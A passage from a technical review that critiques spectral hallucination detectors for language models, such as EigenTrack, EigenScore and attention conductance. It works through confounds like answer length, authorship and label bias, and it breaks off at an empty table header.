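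Spectral signatures add little computation to running a model. For EigenTrack's matrix of 30 rows and 32,768 columns, computing the dot products of each new token's vector with those in the window takes about a million multiplications. The remaining step is to compute the eigenvalues of a 30 × 30 matrix. A model with seven billion parameters needs roughly seven billion multiplications to process the token, so the signature adds about 0.02%. Checking all 30 million features of a dictionary like Lindsey and colleagues' would take more than 120 billion multiplications per token, if each feature were computed from a vector of 4,096 numbers.

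Spectra take little compute, but monitoring one chosen feature takes even less. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also describe a tool that reads named concepts from a model's intermediate layers with a single linear map at each layer. The advantage of spectral signatures over these methods is that they don't depend on anyone having found the right feature or concept. A covariance spectrum uses the whole activation vector, including the part that a dictionary would leave to its error nodes, and an attention spectrum measures the weights that an attribution graph holds fixed. A researcher can compute the spectral entropy for every token of every answer, including answers to the three quarters of prompts on which circuit tracing gives no satisfying result, and use it to choose which answers are worth an afternoon of tracing.

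## Whether a spectrum supports one account of the failure

A spectral signature can identify answers worth investigating without explaining why they are wrong. It explains the failure only if it supports one account over its rivals. EigenTrack is a good test case because its designers have used the same results to support two opposite accounts.

### Spikes that appear and spikes that fade

In the first version of Ettori and colleagues' paper, published in September 2025, a failing model's activations gain structure, so spikes break out of the noise and spectral entropy falls. In the revised version, the activations drift towards noise instead, so spikes fade and entropy rises.

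The AUROCs, which are the same in both versions, fit either account because the classifier learns the direction of each change from labelled examples. They improve with model size, which could mean that larger models have more structure to lose or that a new spike is easier to see against their steadier background. Questions about European law are easier to detect than hallucinations, but this also fits either account, because unfamiliar text could disrupt the model's usual structure or impose its own.

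The accounts do disagree about the direction in which each descriptor should move. The last column below describes the plots for LLaMa-3B.

| Descriptor | If failure adds structure | If failure removes structure | Hallucinated answers in the plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | lower | higher | higher |
| Distance from the noise law | larger | smaller | smaller |
| Sum of leading eigenvalues | larger | smaller | larger |

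Entropy and distance from noise favour the revised account. The 2025 text already reported both findings when describing the plots, although they contradicted the theory in the same paper. Ettori and colleagues were right to bring the theory into line with the plots. But they now describe the drift towards noise as "confirmed empirically by EigenTrack", and plots can't confirm a hypothesis that was rewritten to fit them. Confirming it would take new data, such as the average entropy of factual and hallucinated answers in each of the other six models.

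Ettori's thesis gives opposing accounts of how hallucination changes the spectrum. In one passage, Ettori writes that contexts which induce hallucination produce "correlated, low-rank perturbations", which would appear as new spikes. Nearby passages describe the activations as collapsing towards randomness, and associate hallucination with spikes that sink back into the noise. A discussion of models that process both images and text links hallucination to spurious outlying eigenvalues. Ettori also writes that hallucination should make the spectrum fluctuate abruptly, but in the plots the median eigenvalue is more stable during hallucinated answers than during factual ones.

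Each account could be right about a different kind of failure. A model that firmly follows a false association might concentrate its activity in a few directions, while a model that is guessing might spread it across many. In that case, neither a rise nor a fall in entropy would indicate failure in general, and a researcher would need to know the kind of failure before interpreting the change.

### Larger eigenvalues in a flatter spectrum

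The last row of the table doesn't conflict with the other rows, although it seems to support the first account. The thesis doesn't normalise the leading sum, so the sum also grows with the overall size of the activations. It can rise while the leading directions' share of the variance falls, as the two invented spectra below show for the top two eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalues | Sum of top two | Share of top two | Spectral entropy |
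|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 0.71 |
| 10, 5, 3, 2 | 15 | 75% | 1.21 |

Both the paper and the thesis interpret the larger sums as evidence that hallucinated answers concentrate variance in a few directions. The sums can't support that interpretation because variance is less concentrated in the second spectrum than in the first.

The larger sums more likely mean that the activations were larger. In the example, the total rises from 10 to 20, so the average squared length of the token vectors doubles. The median eigenvalue in the plots was also higher for hallucinated answers, as it would be if the whole spectrum had grown.

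Reporting shares instead of sums would remove the effect of size, but the shares would still need interpretation. Suppose five directions hold 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5% of the variance, and later hold 45, 45, 4, 3 and 3%. The top two directions' share rises from 85 to 90%, yet entropy also rises, from 0.78 to 1.06, because one dominant direction has become two. A model with two strong candidate answers might produce a change like this, and calling it a drift towards noise would be misleading.

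### What closeness to noise measures

The revised account also depends on the Marchenko-Pastur law being a sensible baseline for activations. Ettori and colleagues argue that it is, partly because layer normalisation centres the activations. But LLaMa-type models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without subtracting their average. For example, layer normalisation turns the vector (3, 5) into (−1, 1), whose average is zero, while RMSNorm turns it into about (0.73, 1.21), whose average is 0.97.

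Neither method removes what different tokens have in common. Activations are typically anisotropic, meaning that the token vectors cluster around some directions. Suppose a window holds 30 vectors of equal length, each pair with a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean perpendicular). Without centring, the leading direction accounts for 52% of the total, and the entropy is 2.32, out of a maximum of 3.40. If the similarity falls to 0.4, the entropy rises to 2.63. An answer that lists unrelated names might lower the similarity, whether or not the names are correct.

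A single token can have an even larger effect. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described "massive activations", a few coordinates whose values can be thousands of times larger than usual. These tend to occur at the first token of a text and at some early punctuation marks, so whether a window contains one depends on where the window starts.

For example, suppose a window holds 30 perpendicular vectors, each with a squared length of 21,504. (Unit-variance noise has this expected squared length across seven joined layers of 3,072 coordinates, which is what EigenTrack would use if it sampled every fourth layer of LLaMa-3B.) If one coordinate of 1,000 is added to one of the vectors, the leading direction accounts for 62% of the total squared length, and the entropy falls from 3.40 to 1.94. When the window moves past that token, the entropy returns to 3.40, as it would if the model's activity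 had suddenly turned into noise.

Joining layers also violates the law's assumption of independence, because each layer's vector is the previous layer's vector plus an update. Ettori acknowledges that activations are not perfectly independent. For 30 tokens and 21,504 independent dimensions, the law predicts that unit-variance noise has non-zero eigenvalues between about 664 and 771. If the seven layers were instead identical copies of the same noise, the range would widen to about 582 to 865. An eigenvalue of 800 from that noise would look like a spike when compared with the first range. Real layers are neither independent nor identical, so the correct range differs from both and depends on how strongly the layers are correlated.

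Even if all the assumptions held, closeness to noise would add little information beyond entropy. Noise has a nearly flat spectrum in windows this short (here its entropy is within 0.001 of the maximum), so resembling noise is almost the same as being flat. Higher entropy, narrower gaps and a smaller distance from the noise law are therefore largely the same finding. But a flat spectrum doesn't have to come from noise. If 30 tokens had vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, all 30 eigenvalues would be equal, even if every vector represented something precise.

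A missing spike is also weak evidence that structure is absent, because a pattern in such a window becomes visible only when its variance is at least about 28 times that of the noise.

Another difficulty is that one of the two measures Ettori and colleagues use for distance from noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if even one eigenvalue falls outside the range of the noise law. The divergence averages the logarithm of the observed density divided by the noise density, which is zero outside that range. A program can avoid infinite values by sorting the eigenvalues into bins and giving every bin a tiny minimum probability under the noise law, but then the result depends on that minimum. If one eigenvalue out of 30 lay alone in a bin outside the range, it would add about 0.35 to the divergence with a minimum of one in a million, and 0.81 with a minimum of one in a trillion.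 If all 30 lay outside, the shape of the noise law would not affect the result.

The paper's other measure, the Wasserstein distance, stays finite. It is the average distance the observed eigenvalues would have to move to match the noise distribution. It depends, though, on the noise variance the researcher assumes, which the paper doesn't specify. With a fixed variance, larger activations would change the distance even if the shape of the spectrum stayed the same. Rescaling the baseline for each window would avoid this, but the distance would then mostly measure how unequal the eigenvalues are.

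*Self-Attention as Transport* points out that the baseline also changes with the number of tokens. With 10 tokens instead of 30, the noise range in the example rises to about 2,059 to 2,244, while the maximum entropy drops from 3.40 to 2.30. EigenTrack's accuracy improves most between 8 and 16 generated tokens, when a window of 25 to 50 tokens either isn't full or still includes part of the prompt. If the window is still filling, entropy will tend to rise in both factual and hallucinated answers. Rising entropy within a single answer therefore isn't evidence of drift, although answers at the same stage can still be compared.

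A better baseline would share more properties with the real data. For attention, *Self-Attention as Transport* compares each matrix with 50 random ones whose rows have matching entropy, and scores how far the real matrix departs from them. On HaluEval, using this score raised the AUROC of a connectivity measure from 0.69 to 0.77 for BERT, an older language model, and lowered it from 0.97 to 0.94 for Pythia-160M. So the signal doesn't come only from the size of the matrices or how concentrated their rows are. For activations, a researcher could shuffle the coordinates of each token's vector separately. This would preserve each vector's length and extreme values, but destroy most of what the tokens share. If hallucinated answers were still closer to their own shuffled versions than factual answers were to theirs, the claim that hallucinated answers lose structure would have much better support.

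### A reversal on mathematics

If a signature corresponds to a general cause of failure, it should move in the same direction on different tasks. Khazem's attention signature doesn't. In addition to his trained classifier, he built a detector with no trained weights, based on the idea that healthy attention should resemble a random symmetric matrix. It uses the spectral form factor,

g(t) = |Σₖ exp(−itλₖ)|² / n²,

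where n is the number of eigenvalues and t sets the scale at which the formula compares them. Khazem first rescales the eigenvalues so that their average spacing is about 1. He then computes g over a range of t and measures how far the curve departs from the average curve for random symmetric matrices of the same size.

On the four factual benchmarks, hallucinated answers departed further from the random-matrix curve than correct ones did. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, correct answers departed further. (One remark in the paper describes the reversal the other way round, but the results section and the discussion agree on this direction.)

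Khazem replies that random-matrix theory "predicts level statistics, not which side of a binary task they correlate with". He proposes setting the direction with one bit of calibration data per task. The reply is mathematically correct, since a theory about the spacing of eigenvalues does not specify which answers are true. But it gives up much of the explanation, because Khazem's introduction presents random-matrix theory as predicting the shape a spectrum should have when reasoning is healthy and when it is broken, which is a prediction about direction.

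Khazem proposes that fragmented attention keeps the model from recovering from errors. If so, fragmentation should do at least as much harm in mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones, as in answering a factual question. Yet in mathematics, the spectra of correct answers look more like those of weakly connected structures. Khazem suggests that valid step-by-step reasoning can produce more structured attention. That is plausible, but it means that the same spectral pattern indicates a breakdown on one task and orderly work on another.

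Calibrating the detector's direction for each task can make it useful. Its mean AUROC was 0.71 with the directions set correctly and would be 0.29 with all of them reversed. An operator would therefore need to know which task each answer belongs to, and some answers belong to more than one. Answering a question about a drug, for example, might require both recalling the recommended dose and calculating how much to give a particular patient.

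Khazem also proves a lower bound on the AUROC, but it doesn't help to choose between explanations because it depends on the absolute difference between the average scores of correct and hallucinated answers, and so holds whichever group scores higher. For the differences he measured, the lower bound is at most 0.31, even before a deduction for sampling error, while guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

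### Bottlenecked and diffuse attention

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura) reports a similar reversal with a measure called conductance. Each way of dividing the tokens into two groups has a ratio, which is the attention that passes between the groups divided by all the attention that the tokens in one group give and receive. The group used is the one with the lower total. Conductance is the lowest ratio over all possible divisions. Calculating it exactly is impractical for long texts, so the paper estimates it from the singular vectors of the attention matrix.

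In the earlier three-token example, the third token gives 0.2 of its attention to each of the other two and keeps 0.6. It gives 1 unit of attention in total and receives 0.6, all from itself. The ratio for separating it from the other two is the attention it gives them divided by all the attention it gives and receives, or 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. If it gave 0.4 to each of the others and kept 0.2, the ratio would be 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67.

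Dahlem and colleagues ran models on responses supplied by the benchmarks. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated responses had much lower conductance than factual ones on HaluEval (d = −2.6), but slightly higher conductance on MedHallu, a benchmark of medical questions (d = +0.3). If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the direction was set correctly for each benchmark, the AUROC would be about 0.97 on HaluEval, a very strong signal, and 0.58 on MedHallu, a weak one.

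The proposed explanation is that attention can fail in two ways. In bottlenecked routing, attention concentrates on a few positions and leaves out relevant context, which lowers conductance. In diffuse routing, attention spreads so widely that it dilutes the relevant information, which raises conductance. On this account, HaluEval mostly contains failures from bottlenecked routing, and MedHallu failures from diffuse routing.

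Both patterns are possible in an ordinary language model, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Suppose each token in a 200-token text divides its attention equally among itself and the nine tokens before it. Splitting the text in the middle then gives a conductance of about 0.02. If each token instead divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, the same split gives about 0.53. Dahlem and colleagues prove that for a window of fixed size, the conductance of the middle split approaches zero as the text gets longer, while for uniform attention no split between earlier and later tokens gives less than 0.2. They conclude that neither high nor low conductance can indicate failure in every case. But the proof concerns the attention patterns, neither of which is inherently wrong, and it doesn't establish which pattern will accompany hallucinations on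 a particular benchmark.

The measurements give the two-kinds account some support. When Dahlem and colleagues divided the responses into thirds by conductance, the lowest third contained an average of 47.5% of the hallucinations on HaluEval, and the highest third contained 45.1% on MedHallu. An even spread would put about 33% in each. In Pythia-160M, hallucinated HaluEval responses also had lower conductance in all 12 layers, while hallucinated MedHallu responses had higher conductance only in the middle layers. A single process that only changed sign would probably affect the same layers on both datasets.

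However, the thirds are relative to each benchmark, so a "diffuse" response is diffuse only compared with other responses to similar questions. Dahlem and colleagues used exact calculations for splits between earlier and later tokens, and found that 63% of Pythia-160M's attention patterns on MedHallu fell below the 0.2 floor, compared with 51% on HaluEval. By that measure, attention was more bottlenecked overall on MedHallu, the benchmark whose failures they call diffuse. Some of those failures might have lower conductance than a "bottlenecked" failure on HaluEval.

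Their explanation for the strength of the reversal is also uncertain. They suggest that architectures with more bottlenecked heads should show a stronger effect on HaluEval. The share of heads below the floor there was 18% in GPT-2, 51% in Pythia-160M and 80% in the decoder of Flan-T5, a model that reads its input with one network and writes with another. But after adjustment for response length, the AUROCs for their measure of the highest conductance values were 0.68, 0.82 and 0.73, respectively. Flan-T5 had by far the largest share of bottlenecked heads but not the strongest signal. A difference between architectures also can't explain why the direction changes within a single model.

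Conductance may also measure something simpler than the word "routing" suggests. Dahlem and colleagues compared each real attention matrix with random ones in which each token received the same total attention as in the real matrix. Relative to that baseline, conductance was only slightly better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57. Its signal therefore comes largely from which tokens receive attention, much as the signal in LapEigvals came largely from attention sinks. Another of their measures, the second-largest singular value of the normalised attention matrix, still had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 under the same comparison, so it does carry some information about the connections between particular tokens.

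The hardest result to interpret comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Hallucinations there were spread almost evenly across the three thirds. Dahlem and colleagues say this is consistent with a third kind of failure, in which the model lacks the knowledge but its attention is normal. They add that the responses may be too short for the method to work. So low conductance counts as a bottleneck, high conductance as diffusion, and no difference as missing knowledge. Since the account can explain every outcome, these benchmarks alone can't show that it is wrong.

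Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the relationship between routing and failure a "regime-dependent, unidentified parameter", and estimate that a user needs 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the direction and threshold. When they grouped responses by length, the direction was the same in every group for only 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of estimating conductance from short texts.

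Labelled examples of right and wrong answers can show whether low or high conductance signals an error on a given task, but they can't show that there are two kinds of failure. For that, researchers would need failures they had classified without using conductance. For example, they could supply a document that contains the answer, force certain heads to attend only to nearby tokens, and check whether the resulting errors have low conductance. They could then force the same heads to spread their attention evenly and check for high conductance. Questions about facts that never appeared in the training data would provide failures of knowledge for comparison. Low conductance makes an answer suspect on HaluEval but slightly more trustworthy on MedHallu, and without such examples nobody could say in advance which interpretation applied to a new task.

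## Whether the signal tracks failure or something that accompanies it

In most benchmarks, wrong answers differ from right ones in ways other than correctness. They may be longer, respond to more unusual questions or come from a different author. A signature that tracks any of these differences will separate failures from successes, even if it is unrelated to what went wrong inside the model.

### Answer length and disagreement

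*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on questions from three datasets and checked how closely each detector's score followed answer length. For EigenScore, which measures disagreement among ten sampled answers, the correlation was 0.89 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At 0.89, length accounts for about 80% of the variation in the score. The paper used one prompt with five worked examples and one with none, but doesn't state which prompt or which datasets these correlations come from.

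They also used length alone as a detector. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were right.

| Model and prompt | EigenScore | Length of the answer | Average length of the ten samples | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | 0.686 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.760 |
| Llama, five examples | 0.747 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.773 |
| Mistral, no examples | 0.656 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.712 |
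| Mistral, five examples | 0.694 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.732 |

EigenScore beat average length by at most 0.026 and lost to it in the last row. Semantic entropy, which groups the same kind of samples by meaning, beat average length in every row.

EigenScore barely outperforms a word count, which gives little support to the specific claim that it detects uncertainty about meaning. But this doesn't prove that it merely measures length. EigenScore always compares ten vectors, so longer answers don't enlarge its matrix. They do give the model more opportunities to vary what it writes, so the ten samples may disagree more. Length could also be a symptom of failure. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that one early mistake leads to others.

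The labels can exaggerate how well length predicts hallucination, because the study counts refusals as hallucinations and a refusal is usually longer than the one- or two-word answers in the examples. For Llama with five examples, refusals made up about 27% of the "hallucinated" answers on two of the datasets. But Mistral refused far less often, and length predicted its hallucinations about as well, so refusals can't be the main reason length is predictive.

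A larger problem affects studies that label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. A model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so its ROUGE score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct reply counts as a hallucination because the usual threshold is 0.3. For Mistral without examples, EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.817 with ROUGE labels and 0.656 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Because ROUGE labels depend on answer length, any detector that tracks length looks accurate, and length alone reached an AUROC of 0.908.

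### How length enters a spectrum

Length affects signatures computed from a single answer more directly, because the size of the eigenvalues and the maximum entropy both depend on the number of tokens. For pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, going from 10 tokens to 40 lowers the average logarithm of the non-zero eigenvalues by about 1.4 and raises the spectral entropy by about the same amount. A detector could separate the two lengths perfectly, although the noise is the same in both.

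EigenTrack reduces this problem by using a sliding window, whose size stays constant once it is full. However, its recurrent network receives one set of features per token, so it could learn to count tokens. If hallucinated answers were longer or shorter than factual ones, the network could use length to tell them apart. Ettori and colleagues don't report the lengths of the two groups.

Attention also depends on text length. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the i-th token gives itself a weight of 1/i. The average weight that tokens give themselves is then 0.29 in a text of ten tokens and 0.05 in a text of a hundred. Simple rescaling may not remove such effects. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem and colleagues) reports that a second eigenvalue computed for GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing the eigenvalue by the square root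 of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Dahlem and colleagues also measured how well length alone separates hallucinated from factual responses, using 300 responses from each of three benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Hallucinated responses tend to be longer on HaluEval but slightly shorter on MedHallu.

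Counting tokens gives an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval because of how its designers built the dataset. They had ChatGPT write the false answers but took the right answers from the short references in HotpotQA, so a long answer is mainly a sign that ChatGPT wrote it. The conductance difference in Pythia-160M would give an AUROC of about 0.97 on HaluEval, which is less impressive given the result from counting tokens.

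Dahlem and colleagues use length-controlled AUROC to remove this advantage. They sort the responses by length and divide them into bands with equal numbers of responses. They use the smallest number of bands for which every band has at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one factual response, and a rank correlation between score and length below 0.10 in absolute value. Within each band, they fit a straight line that predicts score from length, subtract the prediction from the score, and compute the AUROC of what remains. They then average the AUROCs, weighting each band by its number of such pairs.

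For example, suppose there are 300 responses in three bands.

| Band | Hallucinated | Factual | Pairs | Weight | AUROC within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Long | 90 | 10 | 900 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The length-controlled AUROC is 0.66. A detector that used only a response's length band would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.86 but a length-controlled AUROC of 0.50, because it would give every response in a band the same score.

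This adjustment lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. The AUROC for conductance in Pythia-160M on HaluEval fell by 0.13. AUROCs for measures of hidden activations fell by about 0.09, while the AUROC for the entropy of the model's output probabilities hardly changed.

Dahlem and colleagues report that their attention measures keep AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 after the adjustment. Those two figures are the lowest and highest scores for a single model, Pythia-160M, on HaluEval. Their main comparison tests three measures on 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and 30 of the 45 scores are below 0.62, including every score on TruthfulQA. Newer models with up to eight billion parameters gave fairly steady results on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 for the two stronger measures.

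Length also doesn't explain all of the signal in the covariance spectra of hidden activations. LLM-Check, an earlier detector that needs no trained classifier, averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of a hidden-activation covariance matrix. Its length-controlled AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, and it was often the best method in the comparison.

The adjusted figures warrant some caution, especially on HaluEval. Only a few percent of the shortest quarter of its responses are hallucinated, compared with about 99% of the longest quarter, so most of the usable comparisons come from responses of medium length. The minimum of 25 pairs is also lenient, since five hallucinated and five factual responses meet it. Because Dahlem and colleagues use the labels to choose whether high or low scores indicate hallucination, even a useless measure will tend to score slightly above 0.5.

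Comparing only answers of similar length can discard part of the real signal, because losing track of the facts may itself make a model write longer answers. A length-controlled AUROC shows whether a signature adds information beyond the token count, but not whether that information concerns the failure or some other property of the text, such as its author.

### A simpler version of EigenTrack

Dahlem and colleagues also built their own version of EigenTrack. Its length-controlled AUROC on HaluEval was 0.63 for GPT-2, 0.62 for BERT and 0.60 for Pythia-160M, and it did little better than guessing in most other cases. The original scored between 0.82 and 0.94, but the two tests differ in nearly every respect.

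| | Original | Dahlem and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | recurrent network | logistic regression, which is linear |
| Language models | one billion parameters or more | small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M |
| Answers | generated by the model under study, up to 128 tokens | supplied by the benchmark, with a median of seven tokens on HaluEval |
| Hallucinated class on HaluEval | mostly answers to an unrelated question | false answers to the original question |
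| Score | ordinary AUROC | length-controlled AUROC |

The short answers alone might explain much of the gap. The original detector improves most between 8 and 16 tokens, so a typical HaluEval response ends before the detector becomes useful. Replacing the recurrent network with a linear classifier also removes the memory that Ettori and colleagues consider important.

In five of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the new version scored exactly 0.50, with a confidence interval of zero width. If the classifier had scored responses at random, its result would have varied when the researchers resampled them. The lack of variation suggests that it gave every response the same score, which means it had learned nothing from the features. These results are weak evidence against the original detector, but they show that its high AUROCs don't automatically carry over to other models and other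 kinds of hallucination.

### Questions that don't fit the passage

The fourth row of the table matters most for interpreting EigenTrack. Ettori and colleagues use unrelated questions, which avoids HaluEval's problem with authorship because the same model writes both kinds of answer. But the classes then also differ in whether the question fits the passage.

A detector could do very well by registering only that difference. Suppose that the judge labels 90% of the answers to unrelated questions as hallucinated, and 10% of the answers to matching ones. With equal numbers of each kind of question, a detector that recognised unrelated questions perfectly, and ignored the answers, would have an AUROC of 0.90. EigenTrack scored 0.894 on LLaMa-7B. (The percentages are invented, since the paper doesn't report how often the judge's verdict departed from the type of question.)

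A mismatch between the passage and the question could plausibly flatten the spectrum too. A model that reads about a medieval bridge and is then asked about a pop singer may represent both topics at once, which would spread its activations over more directions. Entropy would rise and the gaps would narrow, as in the plots that Ettori and colleagues interpret as a drift towards noise.

The mismatch would also be another explanation for why the detector works early in an answer, since it is there before the model starts writing. The detector starts near chance, which seems to count against this explanation, because a mismatch should be detectable from the first token if the window included the end of the prompt. But if the window held only generated tokens, the first spectrum would have just one non-zero eigenvalue and its entropy would be zero for every answer, so the detector would start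 near chance whatever it later detected.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing correct and incorrect responses to both related and unrelated questions. A model can respond correctly to an unrelated question by pointing out that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and it can still answer a related question incorrectly. If EigenTrack distinguished correct from incorrect responses within each type of question, the mismatch between question and passage couldn't be the reason.

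### Proofs by people and proofs by models

Noël's work on mathematical proofs has a similar problem with authorship. People wrote the valid proofs and models wrote the invalid ones, so a test for human authorship would at first have identified the valid proofs perfectly. He later relabelled between 33 and 51 of the model-written proofs as valid, depending on which language model processed them. On the revised labels, a perfect authorship detector would still classify 403 to 421 of the 454 proofs correctly, or 89 to 93%, which is higher than his own accuracies of 83 to 86% under nested cross-validation.

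Noël ran two controls to address this. In the stronger one, corrupting human-written proofs raised HFER with an effect size of d = 1.10. People wrote the underlying proofs in both groups, so whether a person or a model wrote the proof can't be the whole explanation for the signal, at least for Llama-3.2-1B. But if HFER followed bell curves of equal width in the two groups, the best threshold at this effect size would classify only about 71% of the proofs correctly.

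The corruption changed the proofs' length and predictability as well as their logic. Deleting steps shortens a proof, and these measures depend on the number of tokens. For instance, spectral entropy in the last layer fell by 0.22, from 3.01 to 2.79, and shortening a proof by a fifth lowers the maximum possible entropy by the same amount. Substituting a wrong lemma makes the text less predictable, and the model's attention might respond to that instead of the invalid step.

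Noël reports significant degradation in all eight of his comparisons, but in one of them the change goes against his theory. Smoothness in layer 6 rose from 0.970 to 0.986 in the corrupted proofs, although the theory predicts that invalid proofs are less smooth. A useful further control would be to edit proofs without making them invalid, such as by replacing a lemma with an unusual but correct alternative or removing a redundant step. If HFER rose as much after those edits, it would be responding to disruption in general.

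Noël's other control compares 16 valid proofs with 16 invalid ones, all written by models and all rejected by Lean. The Fiedler value in the last layer separated the groups with d = 1.30, while the other measures did not reach significance. He calls this result suggestive but not definitive, and attributes the lack of significance to the small sample.

A more serious flaw is that the 16 valid proofs come from those Noël relabelled, which he had looked at because the spectral classifier accepted them. Selecting proofs this way produces a spectral difference even if the measures have nothing to do with validity. If a score were pure chance, the 45 highest-scoring of 300 proofs would still differ from the rest by about d = 2.8 on that score. They would also differ by about 0.5 on a second score that had a correlation of 0.29 with the first, the size of the correlation Noël found between HFER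 and the Fiedler value in one layer. Selection could therefore account for part or all of the 1.30, depending on how closely the final-layer Fiedler value is related to the measure that picked out the proofs, so this control adds very little to the first.

Noël also argues that the classifier doesn't rely on proof length, because its accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B is between 91% and 98% in each of five length bands. But a rule based only on length would also be accurate in every band if nearly all the short proofs were valid and nearly all the long ones invalid. Length-controlled AUROCs would settle whether the classifier relies on length.

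### Labels that follow the classifier

The relabelling also affects the main results. Noël inspected the proofs that the classifier accepted but Lean had rejected, and often concluded that they were mathematically sound. One example is a proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The statement is true and the proof is a single command, but Lean ran out of time. Noël infers from such cases that the signature tracks "Platonic validity", the logical coherence of a proof regardless of whether Lean accepts it.

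Lean rejects some sound proofs for technical reasons, so correcting the labels is reasonable in principle. But the corrections began with the classifier's verdicts, so each one turns an apparent error by the classifier into a success. If the threshold stays the same, relabelling 33 to 51 of the 454 proofs adds 7 to 11 percentage points to the classifier's accuracy. Some of the proofs that both Lean and the classifier rejected may also be sound, and correcting those labels would lower the accuracy.

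The revised labels also differ between language models. Between 187 and 205 proofs count as valid, depending on which model's attention Noël was analysing. A proof's logical validity can't depend on which model reads it, so the labels must partly reflect the classifier's behaviour.

Two people audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and agreed closely on why Lean had rejected them. They judged 19 semantically valid with minor structural problems, and attributed 14 rejections to missing imports or other faults in the environment, 7 to time limits and 4 to syntax or version problems. The classifier had accepted the other 7, about one in seven of those audited, even though they were incomplete and the model that wrote them had written that it had failed.

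The audit supports the narrower point that many of Lean's rejections were technical. It can't show that the classifier recognises sound proofs, because it covers only proofs that the classifier accepted. To test that, mathematicians would have to judge all 300 model-written proofs without knowing the classifier's verdicts, and the same labels would have to apply to every model.

The single-command example is also a strange illustration of coherent reasoning, because the proof has no chain of steps that could be coherent or incoherent. The command has Lean simplify the arithmetic, and a model could write the same command after a false statement about remainders. The two texts would then differ only in the theorem.

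### Independent comparisons

Independent tests of detectors avoid some of these problems because they use the same data and labels for every method. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with four main language models. The tasks included question answering, summarisation, mathematics, coding and tool calling. Each model generated its own responses, GPT-4o-mini labelled them, and the researchers left out refusals. EigenScore is the only detector in the comparison whose score comes directly from eigenvalues. The table shows its average AUROC on question answering alongside those of four other detectors.

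| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden activations | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

EigenScore's designers reported AUROCs between about 0.77 and 0.84 and found it better than word overlap. Here it scores well below those figures and behind word overlap on all four models. SAPLMA benefits from labelled training examples, but perplexity and word overlap don't use any. EigenScore and semantic entropy are again nearly tied, although Janiak and colleagues found semantic entropy clearly ahead.

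EigenScore did better on some other tasks. For code written by Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC of 0.721 was the highest of any method, and it reached 0.820 on mathematics with Qwen3-14B. On summaries it was between 0.50 and 0.54 for all four models. No method was best in every case, and Li and colleagues conclude that how well a detector works depends on both the task and the language model.

Their version may understate how well EigenScore can perform. They sampled five answers to each question instead of the usual ten, and by default they represent an answer as the average of its tokens' activations, while EigenScore's designers got better results with only the last token's activations. The benchmark doesn't include EigenTrack or LapEigvals. The closest to an independent test of EigenTrack is still the linear version that Dahlem and colleagues ran on answers a few tokens long.

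## What eigenvalues leave out

An eigenvalue of the activations' covariance matrix gives the variance along some direction, but not the direction itself. A signature computed only from eigenvalues would therefore omit what the activations represent, even if it tracked failure perfectly.

### Rotated and reordered activations

As before, let H be the N × d matrix of token vectors in a window, with C = HᵀH / N. Rotating activation space multiplies H on the right by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, and the covariance matrix becomes QᵀCQ. If v is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, then

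(QᵀCQ)(Qᵀv) = QᵀCv = λ(Qᵀv),

so the rotated activations have the same eigenvalue, with Qᵀv as its eigenvector. Reordering the tokens multiplies H on the left by a permutation matrix P. Since PᵀP = I, (PH)ᵀ(PH) = HᵀH, and C doesn't change at all. Both results also hold if the researcher subtracts the average activation first.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, one for the place a token refers to and one for the date.

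| Window | Token vectors (place, date) | Variance in place | Variance in date | Eigenvalues | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
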